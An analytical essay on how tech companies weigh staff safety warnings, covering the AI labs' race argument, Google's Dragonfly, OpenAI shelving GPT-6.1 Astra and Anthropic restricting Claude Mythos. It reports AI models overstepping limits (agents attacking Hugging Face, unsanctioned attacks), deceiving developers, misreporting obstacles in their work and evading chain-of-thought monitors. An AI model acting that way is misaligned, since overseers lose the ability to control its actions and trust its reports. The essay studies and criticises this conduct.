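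The AI labs are unusual because their leaders largely accept the warnings. Zuckerberg doubted that beauty filters did real harm, and Rush trusted his hull and its alarm, but executives at OpenAI and Anthropic say publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe. Their justification therefore depends heavily on what their rivals would do if they stopped.

### The argument from 2015 to 2026

In May 2015, seven months before he helped launch OpenAI, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that he thought it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

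In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made it policy to work at the cutting edge of AI, arguing that advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. It also promised that if another careful project with compatible values came close to building human-level AI first, it would stop competing and help that project.

Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI in 2021 and have long presented their company as the more safety-minded of the two (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic called its position "a calculated bet", reasoning that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. That month its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the transition to such AI as "both turbulent and inevitable" in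 an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

By the autumn the labs' leaders sounded less resigned. In July more than 1,100 employees of the leading labs, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to Fortune (2026). In September Pachocki urged the whole industry to slow down, SiliconANGLE reported. Altman said "We have a choice in front of us" at the UN Security Council that month, where Amodei also spoke.

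AI development can be both "inevitable" and "a choice" if no lab can stop it alone but labs and governments could slow it together. Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to create modern AI, complained in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* that companies admit the risks are catastrophic, offer no convincing technical solution and say they are locked in a race.

### The staff who left and the staff who agreed

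Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces the thread he posted that evening, in which he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it well but thought nobody else would act responsibly, "so they must do it themselves, despite the risk".

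Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors (*Scoop*, 2026). He worried that pressure to race would force it to cut corners in the future. His warning is therefore a forecast, and it is weaker evidence about Anthropic's conduct so far than the two employees' emails are about OpenAI's. He left Anthropic after only four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, which makes it hard to accuse him of self-interest, although he still owned shares in OpenAI.

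Two senior people who stayed at Anthropic backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI much smarter than any human. His post appears in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

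Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes him as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Commercial pressure explains why companies keep building but doesn't justify it. If Marks is right about senior staff, the labs' leaders can't claim to be unaware of the risks.

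Neither company immediately answered the Associated Press's questions about Coxon. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) summarizes an essay he published in The Atlantic on October 3. In it, he objected to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge, and called for precautions more like those in nuclear power and aviation.

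Robinson described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). Like Vaughan, he blamed the organization's culture, not its employees' character. OpenAI replied that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra only days earlier, so the reply has some substance. But it had also started training a much more powerful model on August 28, about five weeks after learning that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

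On October 8, Bengio (2026) published an open letter telling the labs' researchers that anyone who truly put safety first should leave. He rejected the claim that America must beat China and each company's claim that only it would use the technology morally. He thought no company and neither country was ready to build such AI safely. He conceded that insiders have information and resources that outsiders lack.

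The letter was also a recruitment pitch for LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to build AI that is safe by design. He stressed that it has no shareholders. Nonprofit status alone is not much reassurance, because OpenAI also began as a nonprofit.

Advising staff to leave could backfire if the most cautious people go and the labs carry on at the same speed. A departure does more good if it slows the lab down or moves a skilled person to more useful work. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He argued in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety.

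*Scoop — AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, November 2026) reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Mills cited more than two dozen sources. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. People with direct knowledge of the issue feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Mills did not say how many employees held each view, so her report shows a serious internal dispute but not what most staff think.

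An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security. The point about internal models is correct, as OpenAI's agents showed at Hugging Face.

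### A simple model of "if not us, someone worse"

Suppose a fairly careful lab is deciding whether to launch a dangerous system, and a more careless rival may launch one too. Leave the benefits aside and count only expected harm. Four quantities matter:

- H, the harm the careful lab's launch would cause
- R, the greater harm the rival's launch would cause
- p, the probability that the rival launches if the careful lab abstains
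- q, the probability that the rival launches even though the careful lab has launched

Launching leads to an expected harm of H + qR, and abstaining to pR. Launching does less harm only if

H < (p − q) × R.

If H is 1, R is 2 and p is 0.9, the lab's launch passes the test when q is 0.3, because 1 is less than 0.6 × 2, or 1.2. It fails when q is 0.6, because 1 is more than 0.3 × 2, or 0.6. In both cases, the rival is very likely to launch if the lab doesn't. The results differ because of displacement, p − q, which is the extent to which the lab's launch prevents the rival's instead of adding to it.

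"Someone else will do it anyway" is a claim only about how likely a rival is to launch if the lab holds back. It leaves out how likely the rival is to launch if the lab goes ahead. A lab could be right about the first probability and still make things worse by joining the race, because it may only add another competitor. If AI were inevitable in the strictest sense, both probabilities would be 1, and the careful lab's launch would add its own harm to the rival's. Amodei presumably meant that the technology will arrive, not that nobody can affect who builds it.

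Dividing both sides by R shows that displacement must exceed H/R. A lab half as harmful as its rival must lower the chance of the rival's launch by more than 50 percentage points, while a lab a tenth as harmful must lower it by more than 10. A much safer developer can therefore justify joining a race on far weaker evidence about its rivals than one that is only somewhat safer.

Adding the two harms together isn't quite right for human extinction, which can happen only once. If the careful lab's system has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone and the rival's independently has a 20 percent chance, abstaining carries a risk of 18 percent. Launching carries a risk of about 15 percent if q is 0.3 and about 21 percent if q is 0.6, so whether launching is safer still depends on q.

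### Evidence about displacement

The labs' history suggests that p is high, because several companies can build frontier models and one lab's withdrawal would hardly stop the rest. But it also suggests that q is high, because the founding of OpenAI and then of Anthropic each added a competitor without removing one. Altman wanted someone other than Google to develop advanced AI first, yet Google carried on after OpenAI was founded. OpenAI also carried on after Anthropic's founders left.

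A launch can even make q larger than p, in which case no harmful launch can pass the test. Google might have released a chatbot like Bard eventually, but OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT clearly hastened it.

The number of rivals also matters. If five careless rivals each have an independent 50 percent chance of launching, the chance that at least one launches is about 97 percent. If the careful lab's entry leads one of them to give up completely, that chance falls only to about 94 percent. This drop of about 3 percentage points justifies the launch only if the careful lab's system would do less than about a thirtieth of the harm that a careless launch would.

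The labs can reply that displacement can be partial. A customer who uses Claude may not use a more careless company's model, and a rival that launches to a tenth of the audience will probably do less harm. This is reasonable for harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice. It is much less relevant to a model that escapes during testing, since the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack had no customers.

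Abstaining can also delay a technology even when it doesn't prevent it. Several years passed between Google's decision to shelve face search and Clearview's product. During such a delay, researchers may find better safeguards and legislators may act. As defined here, p is the same whether a rival launches next month or in ten years.

### China and the race to be first

Fortune (2025) reported that in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that potentially equalled or beat those of leading American labs at a fraction of the cost. Altman called the competition "invigorating". The release is evidence that powerful models would keep coming if one American company stopped. But it is also evidence of a high q, because OpenAI's early start had not kept DeepSeek out of the market.

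The argument is more persuasive when applied to the race to reach recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. If the winner could gain a lasting lead, p and q would become the chances that a worse rival gets there first. Only one competitor can be first, so a careful lab that wins would displace the others.

This justifies racing only if the lead lasts. Microsoft's six-week lead with Bing did not last, though self-improving AI might be different. The winner would also have to control what it had built. Hubinger says Anthropic has no plan for that yet, and Marks says researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". If nobody can control such a system, a careful lab's version may be almost as dangerous as a careless lab's. H/R would then be close to 1, and no realistic amount of displacement would be enough.

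A lab that could control its system might still reasonably fear what an authoritarian government would do with the same power. This fear is a serious reason to prefer one winner to another, but it doesn't establish how fast the labs have to go. China's pace may depend partly on America's, and it is hard to know how Chinese developers would respond if American ones slowed down. Coxon told Axios there was sometimes "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", and that this could help justify pushing ahead.

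### What the model leaves out

The labs' best argument that the model is too harsh is safety research. Anthropic argued in its 2023 *Core Views on AI Safety* that some of the worst problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, so researchers need access to such systems to study those problems. If their findings also make rivals safer, the launch reduces R. In the failing example, where q is 0.6, the launch would pass if the resulting research cut the rival's harm by more than a third, from 2 to below about 1.33.

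Building powerful AI may help labs learn to make it safe, but only if they do the research and share it. Tech Brew, citing The New Yorker, reported that OpenAI promised in 2023 to give a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control superintelligence, but that the team got only about 1 or 2 percent. A lab can also study a powerful model without selling it, although sales pay for the next one.

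Being at the frontier may also give a company influence over laws and norms. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic had helped pass transparency laws in California and New York and had supported one in Illinois. He argued that the risks now required binding rules, under which frontier models would go through technical testing as airplanes do. Legislators may listen more closely to a company that builds the technology and still asks them to regulate it. Bengio doubts that enough regulation will come in time, even with companies asking for it.

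Racing can also make R larger, because a rival that has to hurry takes less care. In the passing example, where q is 0.3, suppose the launch leads the rival to skip tests, so that the rival's launch would do harm of 3 instead of 2. The expected harm from launching then rises from 1.6 to 1.9. This is more than the 1.8 expected from abstaining, so the launch no longer passes.

The largest omission is the benefits. Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had defeated mathematicians for more than 150 years, and similar progress in medicine could save many lives. A launch that increases expected harm could still be right if it does enough good. But a lab that thinks its rivals would build the same technology anyway can count only the benefits that those rivals would deliver later, less well or not at all. The Riemann proof also didn't depend on a launch, because it came from a model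 that Anthropic had not released.

The model includes only two options, launching and abstaining. Coxon's main proposal was a third, an agreement between American labs to slow down. He thought incidents like the Hugging Face attack had made such agreements more viable. An agreement could simultaneously make every lab less likely to launch, though antitrust law may limit what competitors can agree to. A lab that joins a race while sincerely seeking an agreement is in a better moral position than one that uses the race to argue that agreement is hopeless.

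Coxon also objected that a private company should not be making this gamble. Even a correct calculation of harm wouldn't address his objection, because the people who bear the risk have not agreed to let Anthropic or OpenAI make that calculation for them.

### Why a lab's own estimate is suspect

A lab's leaders have to estimate how harmful their own system is, how harmful a rival's would be and how the rival will react. In September Nolan reported that Anthropic was planning a stock market listing at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was aiming for more than $1 trillion. People with shares in these companies stand to gain a great deal from concluding that the responsible thing is to keep building.

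The bias is more likely to affect comparisons with competitors than to appear as a denial of danger, since Hubinger and Marks were blunt about the danger. Staff see their own company's precautions every day but learn about a rival's mostly from its failures. The resulting comparison is an example of what Bandura described, in which people justify their conduct by comparing it with something worse.

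Small errors can reverse the result. In the passing example, the lab should not launch if it has overestimated its rival's harm by a quarter (2 instead of 1.6) or underestimated its own system's harm by a fifth (1 instead of 1.25).

Every lab except the most careless can truthfully say that some competitor is worse, but that doesn't make any of them acceptably safe. Anthropic's models also broke into outside organizations during testing, and Benton says luck is part of the reason the company hasn't had an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. If he is right, the difference in harm between the leading labs may be much smaller than their staff believe.

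Resignations can make the problem worse, because the people who doubt the argument are the most likely to leave, and the estimates of those who remain may become more confident. Money isn't the only cause. Bengio wrote that he had spent years playing down colleagues' warnings, "believing what I needed to believe", because he loved the work and could not bear to think it might do harm.

Both companies have paused training or delayed models, so evidence can change how fast they go, but it is less clear what would persuade either of them to leave the race. OpenAI's charter once included an answer, but insiders told The New Yorker that the charter no longer guides the company. Anthropic has removed its pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Outsiders have little way to tell whether the argument is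 a rationalization, since a company may have good reasons to revise a promise.

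## Products held back after objections

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each held back a product that they had finished or nearly finished. Google dropped Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, after staff, reporters and politicians criticized it in 2018. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organizations because of its skill at hacking. OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026 because it did badly in safety tests.

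A firm's reasons for holding back a product deserve as much suspicion as its reasons for releasing one. It may call a product too dangerous when the product is only unfinished, or to impress investors. It may also release nearly the same product a few weeks later under another name.

### Dragonfly and the reviewers Google left out

Google ran a censored search engine in China from 2006 until 2010, when it stopped censoring results after hackers broke into its systems and targeted activists' email. It began work on another censored search engine in the spring of 2017. Fortune (2018), relaying The Intercept's sources, reported that Google expanded the project that December after its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, met the Chinese government. Google built an Android app, demonstrated it to Chinese officials and could have launched it in 2019.

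The app would have blocked results on politically sensitive topics. The Intercept also reported that a prototype linked each user's searches to a phone number. This was potentially more dangerous than the censorship because police could use the records to identify who had made a search.

Yonatan Zunger, an engineer who had spent 14 years at Google, worked on Dragonfly for several months in 2017. He feared that the authorities might question or detain people who had used Google to look for banned information. Zunger and three anonymous sources who had also worked on the project told The Intercept (2018) that Scott Beaumont, Google's head of operations in China, did not think this risk serious enough to change course. They said Beaumont and other executives then shut security and privacy staff out of key meetings and tried to sideline a privacy review.

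Gallagher (2018), in *Leadership of Google's Dragonfly Project*, quotes Zunger as saying that Beaumont wanted the review "to be pro forma" and thought it should defer to his views of the product. If that is accurate, no finding by the reviewers would have changed Beaumont's mind, and his case for Dragonfly was a rationalization. However, Zunger had fallen out with Beaumont over the project, and his claims about what Beaumont wanted are weaker evidence than his account of the meetings.

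Managers of Google's Dragonfly project reportedly took no written notes and threatened to fire staff who broke confidentiality. Business Insider's *Google's Dragonfly execs didn't take written notes and isolated internal teams* attributes the secrecy to fear of opposition from employees. This story and most others about the project's inner workings rely on one journalist, Ryan Gallagher of The Intercept, so their repetition in other outlets adds little confirmation.

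### Google's reasons for returning to China

When it entered China in 2006, Google argued that censoring results was bad but that offering Chinese users nothing was worse. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, made a similar case at a WIRED conference in October 2018. He said Google could answer well over 99 percent of queries in China even with censorship, and cited cancer treatment as a subject on which people there needed better information. He had a point, since a Chinese student died in 2016 after paying for an ineffective cancer treatment he had found through Baidu, the country's leading search engine.

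This is a reasonable answer to people who thought any censorship unacceptable, but it doesn't address Zunger's objection. Someone who searches ten times a day would make about three searches a month that fall in the other 1 percent, and those are the ones most likely to interest the police. Google could have improved medical information without tying searches to phone numbers, if the Chinese government had allowed it. If the government insisted on the link, the better information would have come with the danger Zunger had described.

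After Dragonfly became public, Pichai told staff that it was exploratory and that Google was not close to launching search in China. But Gallagher (2018), in *Leaked Transcript of Private Meeting Contradicts Google’s Official Story on China*, published remarks from July in which Ben Gomes, Google's head of search, had told the Dragonfly team that the company was aiming to launch in six to nine months, though he said circumstances might change. Dragonfly had a target date and a working app, so it was well past exploration, even if nobody had approved the launch. Meta later also called NameTag exploratory after building a prototype.

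### Which pressure ended Dragonfly

The Intercept revealed the project on August 1, 2018. That month, The New York Times reported that about 1,400 employees had signed a letter saying they lacked the information to make ethical decisions about their work. Jack Poulson, a research scientist, resigned in protest and said a handful of others had done the same.

Politicians of both parties also objected. Senators wrote to Pichai, and Keith Enright, Google's chief privacy officer, had to answer questions about the plan in the Senate. In October, Vice President Mike Pence called on Google to "immediately end development of the Dragonfly app". Pichai told a House committee on December 11 that Google had no plans to launch search in China, but would not rule it out.

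A dispute about data seems to have halted the engineers. Google owned 265.com, a Chinese web directory, and the Dragonfly team was studying searches made there to work out what the new search engine would have to censor. Nobody had told the privacy team. In December, The Intercept (2018) reported that privacy staff had learned of this from its earlier coverage and confronted the executives in charge. The engineers lost access to the data, and two sources said this had effectively ended the work.

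Private dissent alone had achieved little. Zunger objected in 2017, and the project grew. Publicity made a difference because it embarrassed Google and because the company's own reviewers learned from it what their colleagues were doing. That publicity depended on employees who were willing to leak, so it makes little sense to divide the credit between staff and press, who together deserve most of it.

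The politicians' contribution is harder to judge because Pichai's testimony and the report about 265.com came within a week of each other. Congress passed no law against Dragonfly, but it forced executives to describe their plans in public, which made a quiet restart riskier. Google also needed Beijing's permission and might never have received it, in which case the project would have failed even without the critics.

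Some employees did not believe that Google had ended Dragonfly. The Verge reported in March 2019 that they had found about 500 changes to the project's code in December and 400 in January, along with about 100 workers still listed under its budget. Google denied that any work was continuing. Engineers could have made the changes while dismantling the project, and the budget listings could have been out of date. In July, Karan Bhatia, Google's vice president for public policy, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the company had ended Dragonfly, according to *Google Has ‘Terminated’ Project Dragonfly, Its Censored Chinese Search Engine* (Harding, 2019). BuzzFeed News reported that he would not promise that Google would stay out of Chinese search permanently, only that it would consult others first.

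When Google stopped work on a search engine for China, it gave up a chance to reach more than 800 million internet users. It lost no existing revenue, since it had no search business there. It gained little public credit for stopping because it had so obviously acted under pressure. Google is not known to have launched a Chinese search engine since.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help, and planned to release it in October 2026 (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). On September 28, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the launch, and the company confirmed it the same day.

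OpenAI shelved its newest AI model because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Jain described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked without checking back. The two faults are worse together, because a user has no chance to undo the damage if the model conceals that it overstepped its task.

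OpenAI had committed to a standard before it had these results. Before GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI said that after the Hugging Face attack it had paused some training for two weeks and raised its thresholds for alignment. In its safety overview for that model, OpenAI also listed a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", which a model must pass before even the company's own staff can work with it. It is unclear whether GPT-6.1 Astra failed this check or a separate one for public release. Outsiders also can't judge how badly it failed without the scores and the pass mark.

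Jain runs safety rather than a product, and her public role in explaining the decision suggests that her team's findings influenced it. That doesn't show that she could have blocked the launch over Sam Altman's objection. In August Altman had stated a much looser rule, that OpenAI would act "if we felt" that capabilities were outpacing safety (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). An executive who badly wants to launch can more easily avoid feeling that than explain away a failed test.

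Cancelling Astra 6.1 had drawbacks for OpenAI. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) pointed out that the news broke a day before DevDay, the company's event for software developers, and that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models. He expected people to dismiss the announcement as a stunt to excite investors, but noted signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

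The stunt theory is weak for that reason, but OpenAI had other interests in stopping. It had spent two months explaining how its agents came to attack another company, and a second scandal would have been very expensive. Businesses also don't want to buy a model that lies about its work and uses their software without permission. Safety and sales were largely served by the same decision, which made it easier than holding back a model that customers would have loved.

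### What OpenAI released instead

OpenAI said it would reuse the base model, the expensive product of pretraining, for later versions of GPT-6, so it kept most of its investment despite losing the finished model. It released smaller models from the 6.1 line, including GPT-6.1 Terra, and published Terra's safety report, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on October 26. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, less than seven weeks after the earliest release date for GPT-6.1 Astra under the original plan.

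GPT-6.2 Astra was not clearly more honest than the models before it. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) relays OpenAI's summary that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI calls this fault "blocker deception" and covers it in a section of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought.

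OpenAI seems to have reduced the deception to roughly the level of GPT-6 Astra, the model it was already selling, and it added stronger safeguards. But that level was not very reassuring. On the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It had also invented fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments disputing accurate security reviews. The model often appeared to know it was in a simulation, so it might behave better in reality, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

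Mowshowitz argues that even equal scores are a bad sign, because newer models are better at recognizing a test and can do more harm. A standard that compares each model only with the last one can also let deception increase over time. If a company allowed every release to be 5 percent more deceptive than its predecessor, ten releases could raise the rate of deception by 63 percent without breaking the rule. The accepted level of seal damage at NASA rose gradually in the same way. OpenAI has not said that its standard works this way, but a fixed limit would be safer.

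The delay also did not produce an obviously polished product. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that early testers found the new models getting stuck in loops and stopping before finishing a task. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements. Since OpenAI was still changing the models that late, it probably did not take all the time it wanted.

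### Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and said it was far better at hacking than earlier models. The company gave selected organizations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own software. The company itself objected to a general release, and no staff protest is known to have forced the decision to restrict access.

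A model that helps a bank repair its software can also help a thief rob the bank. The thief needs only one weakness, while the bank has to find and fix them all. If defenders get the model before everyone else, they can fix some of those weaknesses first.

In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence. It separated finding a flaw in a program from exploiting it, which means writing code that uses the flaw to break in. It concluded that Mythos Preview was a real jump in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

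This supports Anthropic's caution better than it supports the value of Project Glasswing. Attackers can do a lot with exploits alone, because many computers run software with known flaws that their owners haven't fixed. Defenders need help finding flaws, and the evidence that the model could do this was weaker. Working exploits still help defenders decide which of many reported bugs to repair first.

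Anthropic was seven months ahead, so on trend other developers would have caught up by about November. Anthropic could give defenders some extra months, but it could not stop others from developing the same ability. OpenAI said in early September that GPT-6 Astra had crossed its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. According to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), OpenAI at first limited the model to businesses so that they could address vulnerabilities.

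On June 9, about two months after the restriction, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, its announcement, described safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic kept the division between Fable and Mythos in November, when it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. These are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and organizations that want Mythos must apply for it.

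Anthropic delayed general sales of the model by about two months, then sold most of its capabilities. The sacrifice was modest, but it fits the stated concern, which was hacking rather than the model's other uses. Some of the burden now falls on honest security researchers whose requests go to the weaker model.

The restriction was also good advertising. Refusing to sell a product makes it sound powerful, and organizations that get early access may become large customers. But Epoch found that part of the danger was real, and Semafor reported that the model's capabilities had attracted regulatory scrutiny, which most advertisers try to avoid. Anthropic probably had both safety and commercial motives. The commercial motive would matter more if the company had exaggerated the danger, but it apparently didn't exaggerate the model's ability to exploit flaws.

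Anthropic limited who could use Mythos but did not slow development. In August, days before OpenAI announced that it was pausing some of its work, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were solid enough for it to continue at full speed, Axios reported.

### What made stopping possible

All three companies gave up fairly little by holding back their products. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it had released GPT-6 Astra only 25 days earlier and still had a leading model to sell. Anthropic could sell its other models while Mythos Preview was restricted, and Google's main business did not depend on China. OceanGate, by contrast, could not have shelved Titan without giving up its Titanic dives. Jackson worries about relying on the labs because a lab may have more to lose next time, and a competitor may see its delay as an opportunity.

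A standard set beforehand changes what people have to argue about. OpenAI had made alignment tests a condition of using a model, so anyone who wanted to launch GPT-6.1 Astra had to explain why a failed test shouldn't count. Even a routine rule can have this effect. Google already required a review before anyone analysed people's searches, and the Dragonfly team had skipped it, so Google's privacy team never had to persuade Beaumont that helping Chinese censors was wrong.

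The rule also needs an enforcer whose job doesn't depend on the launch. Beaumont wanted to build Dragonfly and, by Zunger's account, thought reviewers had no right to question him. The privacy staff who cut off the 265.com data did not report to him. The employees who reviewed Bard in 2023 had no comparable power.

Publicity mattered most where these internal checks had failed. Google and Facebook shelved face search without any public campaign, and OpenAI had decided against GPT-6.1 Astra before the press found out. Google's Dragonfly project continued until employees leaked it. Staff had been threatened with firing if they talked about it, which kept it from colleagues who had the power to stop it. Meta deleted the NameTag code the day after WIRED described it.

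## What the cases share and where they differ

Google dropped Dragonfly and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but most of the other firms went ahead after someone inside objected. The table below grades the evidence for each warning and the decision that followed. Evidence is strong if an official inquiry or sworn testimony, backed by documents, covers both. It is medium if authentic documents, named witnesses or a firm's own admissions cover part of the story. It is weak if the account depends mainly on unnamed people, or if nobody outside the firm knows of an internal warning.

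| Case | Who warned, and how | Who decided | Main justification | Evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Thiokol engineers, by teleconference | Thiokol and NASA managers | Engineers could not prove the seals would fail | Strong | Seven people died |
| Clarifai | Liz O'Sullivan, by letter | Matt Zeiler | China was doing it; accuracy saves lives | Medium | Work continued |
| Clearview | No staff warning known | The founders | Photos are public; searches solve crimes | Weak | On sale to police |
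| Meta's NameTag | Reality Labs staff, in a planning document | No launch decision known | Blind people need it; rivals offer it | Medium | Unreleased; Meta deleted the code |
| Instagram filters | Margaret Gould Stewart and colleagues, in emails and a briefing paper | Mark Zuckerberg | No data showing harm | Strong | Ban lifted, then restored for minors in 2026 |
| Uber's test cars | Robbie Miller, by email | Executives of the self-driving unit | One operator could do both jobs | Medium | A pedestrian died |
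| Tesla's Autopilot | Engineers, in proposals for better monitoring | Elon Musk and other executives | Eye tracking was ineffective | Weak | Camera monitoring from 2021 |
| Titan | David Lochridge, in an inspection report | Stockton Rush | Sensors would warn of a failure | Strong | Five people died |
| Google's Bard | Two reviewers, in a risk evaluation | Senior leaders | It was only an experiment | Medium | Launched; no injuries reported at the time |
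| Microsoft's Bing chatbot | Ethicists and other staff, in documents | Executives | Faults can wait (from an email after the launch) | Weak | Launched |
| Meta's AI companions | Ravi Sinha and other safety staff, in messages | Zuckerberg, by others' accounts | Users' freedom of choice | Medium | Launched; teenagers' access suspended in 2026 |
| GPT-4o update | Expert testers, who said it felt off | OpenAI | Trial users liked it | Medium | Withdrawn within days |
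| OpenAI's agent tests | Two employees, by email | Executives | The release schedule | Medium | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| Frontier AI | OpenAI and Anthropic staff, in posts and essays | The labs' leaders | Others would build it anyway | Medium | Development continues, with pauses |
| Dragonfly | Yonatan Zunger, to managers | Scott Beaumont, then Google's leaders | Better information for Chinese users | Medium | Google dropped it |
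| GPT-6.1 Astra | Safety staff, through test results | OpenAI | None | Medium | Shelved |
| Claude Mythos Preview | No staff protest known | Anthropic | None | Medium | Restricted; similar model on general sale two months later |

The staff often wanted only small changes. Thiokol's engineers wanted to wait for warmer weather, Miller wanted a second person in the car, and Meta's staff wanted parents to have an off switch. Executives tended to respond by defending the whole product, which is easier than justifying a refusal to make a small change.

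### Five kinds of claim

Nearly all the justifications concern one of five things: what others will do, the product's benefits, the strength of the evidence, who has the right to decide, and the process.

Zeiler's point about China, David Scalzo's belief that nobody can ban technology and the AI labs' case for staying at the frontier are predictions about what other people will do. They justify a launch only if it prevents more harm by rivals than it causes. A firm can't test these predictions directly, but it can check how its rivals have already acted. For example, Clearview's founders could have learned from Eric Schmidt's public remarks that Google had held back face search.

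Employees make the same prediction about their own jobs. For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers about their ethical concerns at work and interviewed 21 of them. One engineer refused a contract, but "the company hired someone else". Another heard that a client had cancelled the project after he resigned, so the prediction is sometimes wrong.

A benefit is a reason to reject a warning only if the firm would lose that benefit by doing what its staff asked. Rescued children, safer roads and better medical information are all worth having, but firms should compare the product as planned with the product after the requested change. Uber could have worked out how much a second operator would cost and how many test miles it would lose, and Meta could have worked out what adults would lose if parents had an off switch.

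"There is no evidence of harm" is a good answer when somebody has looked for harm in a way that would probably have found it. Nobody had done that for beauty filters. OpenAI tested its flattering model before releasing it, but measured whether users were pleased. Managers can catch this mistake by asking, before they see a test's results, what the results would be if the warning were right. If they would be much the same, a good result should not reassure them. Managers also have to decide who must prove what, which should depend on whether waiting or being wrong would do more harm.

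Some firms argued that the decision belonged to someone else. Meta pointed to its users' freedom and OceanGate to its passengers' waivers, while Scalzo left the matter to the law. An appeal to users' choice works if the people choosing understand the risk and bear most of it. OceanGate could have tested this by showing customers Lochridge's report before they paid and counting how many still wanted to go. Leaving the decision to legislators works only if they know enough about the product and have time to act.

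Claims about process, such as "it's only an experiment", "we can fix it later" and "we have a release date", don't show that the product is safe. They justify going ahead if the firm will notice harm while it can still undo it, or if the requested check would take so long that the delay would be worse than the risk. These claims are the easiest to check because the firm controls its own process. Google, for example, could have written down what result would end the Bard trial and who could end it.

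### Which justifications were rationalizations

The first of the three questions is whether the reasons were given before or at the time of the decision. Zuckerberg, Rush and OpenAI's executives gave theirs in time, but Clearview did not give child protection as a reason until later. Microsoft can't be judged on this question because its executive's email came after Bing's launch.

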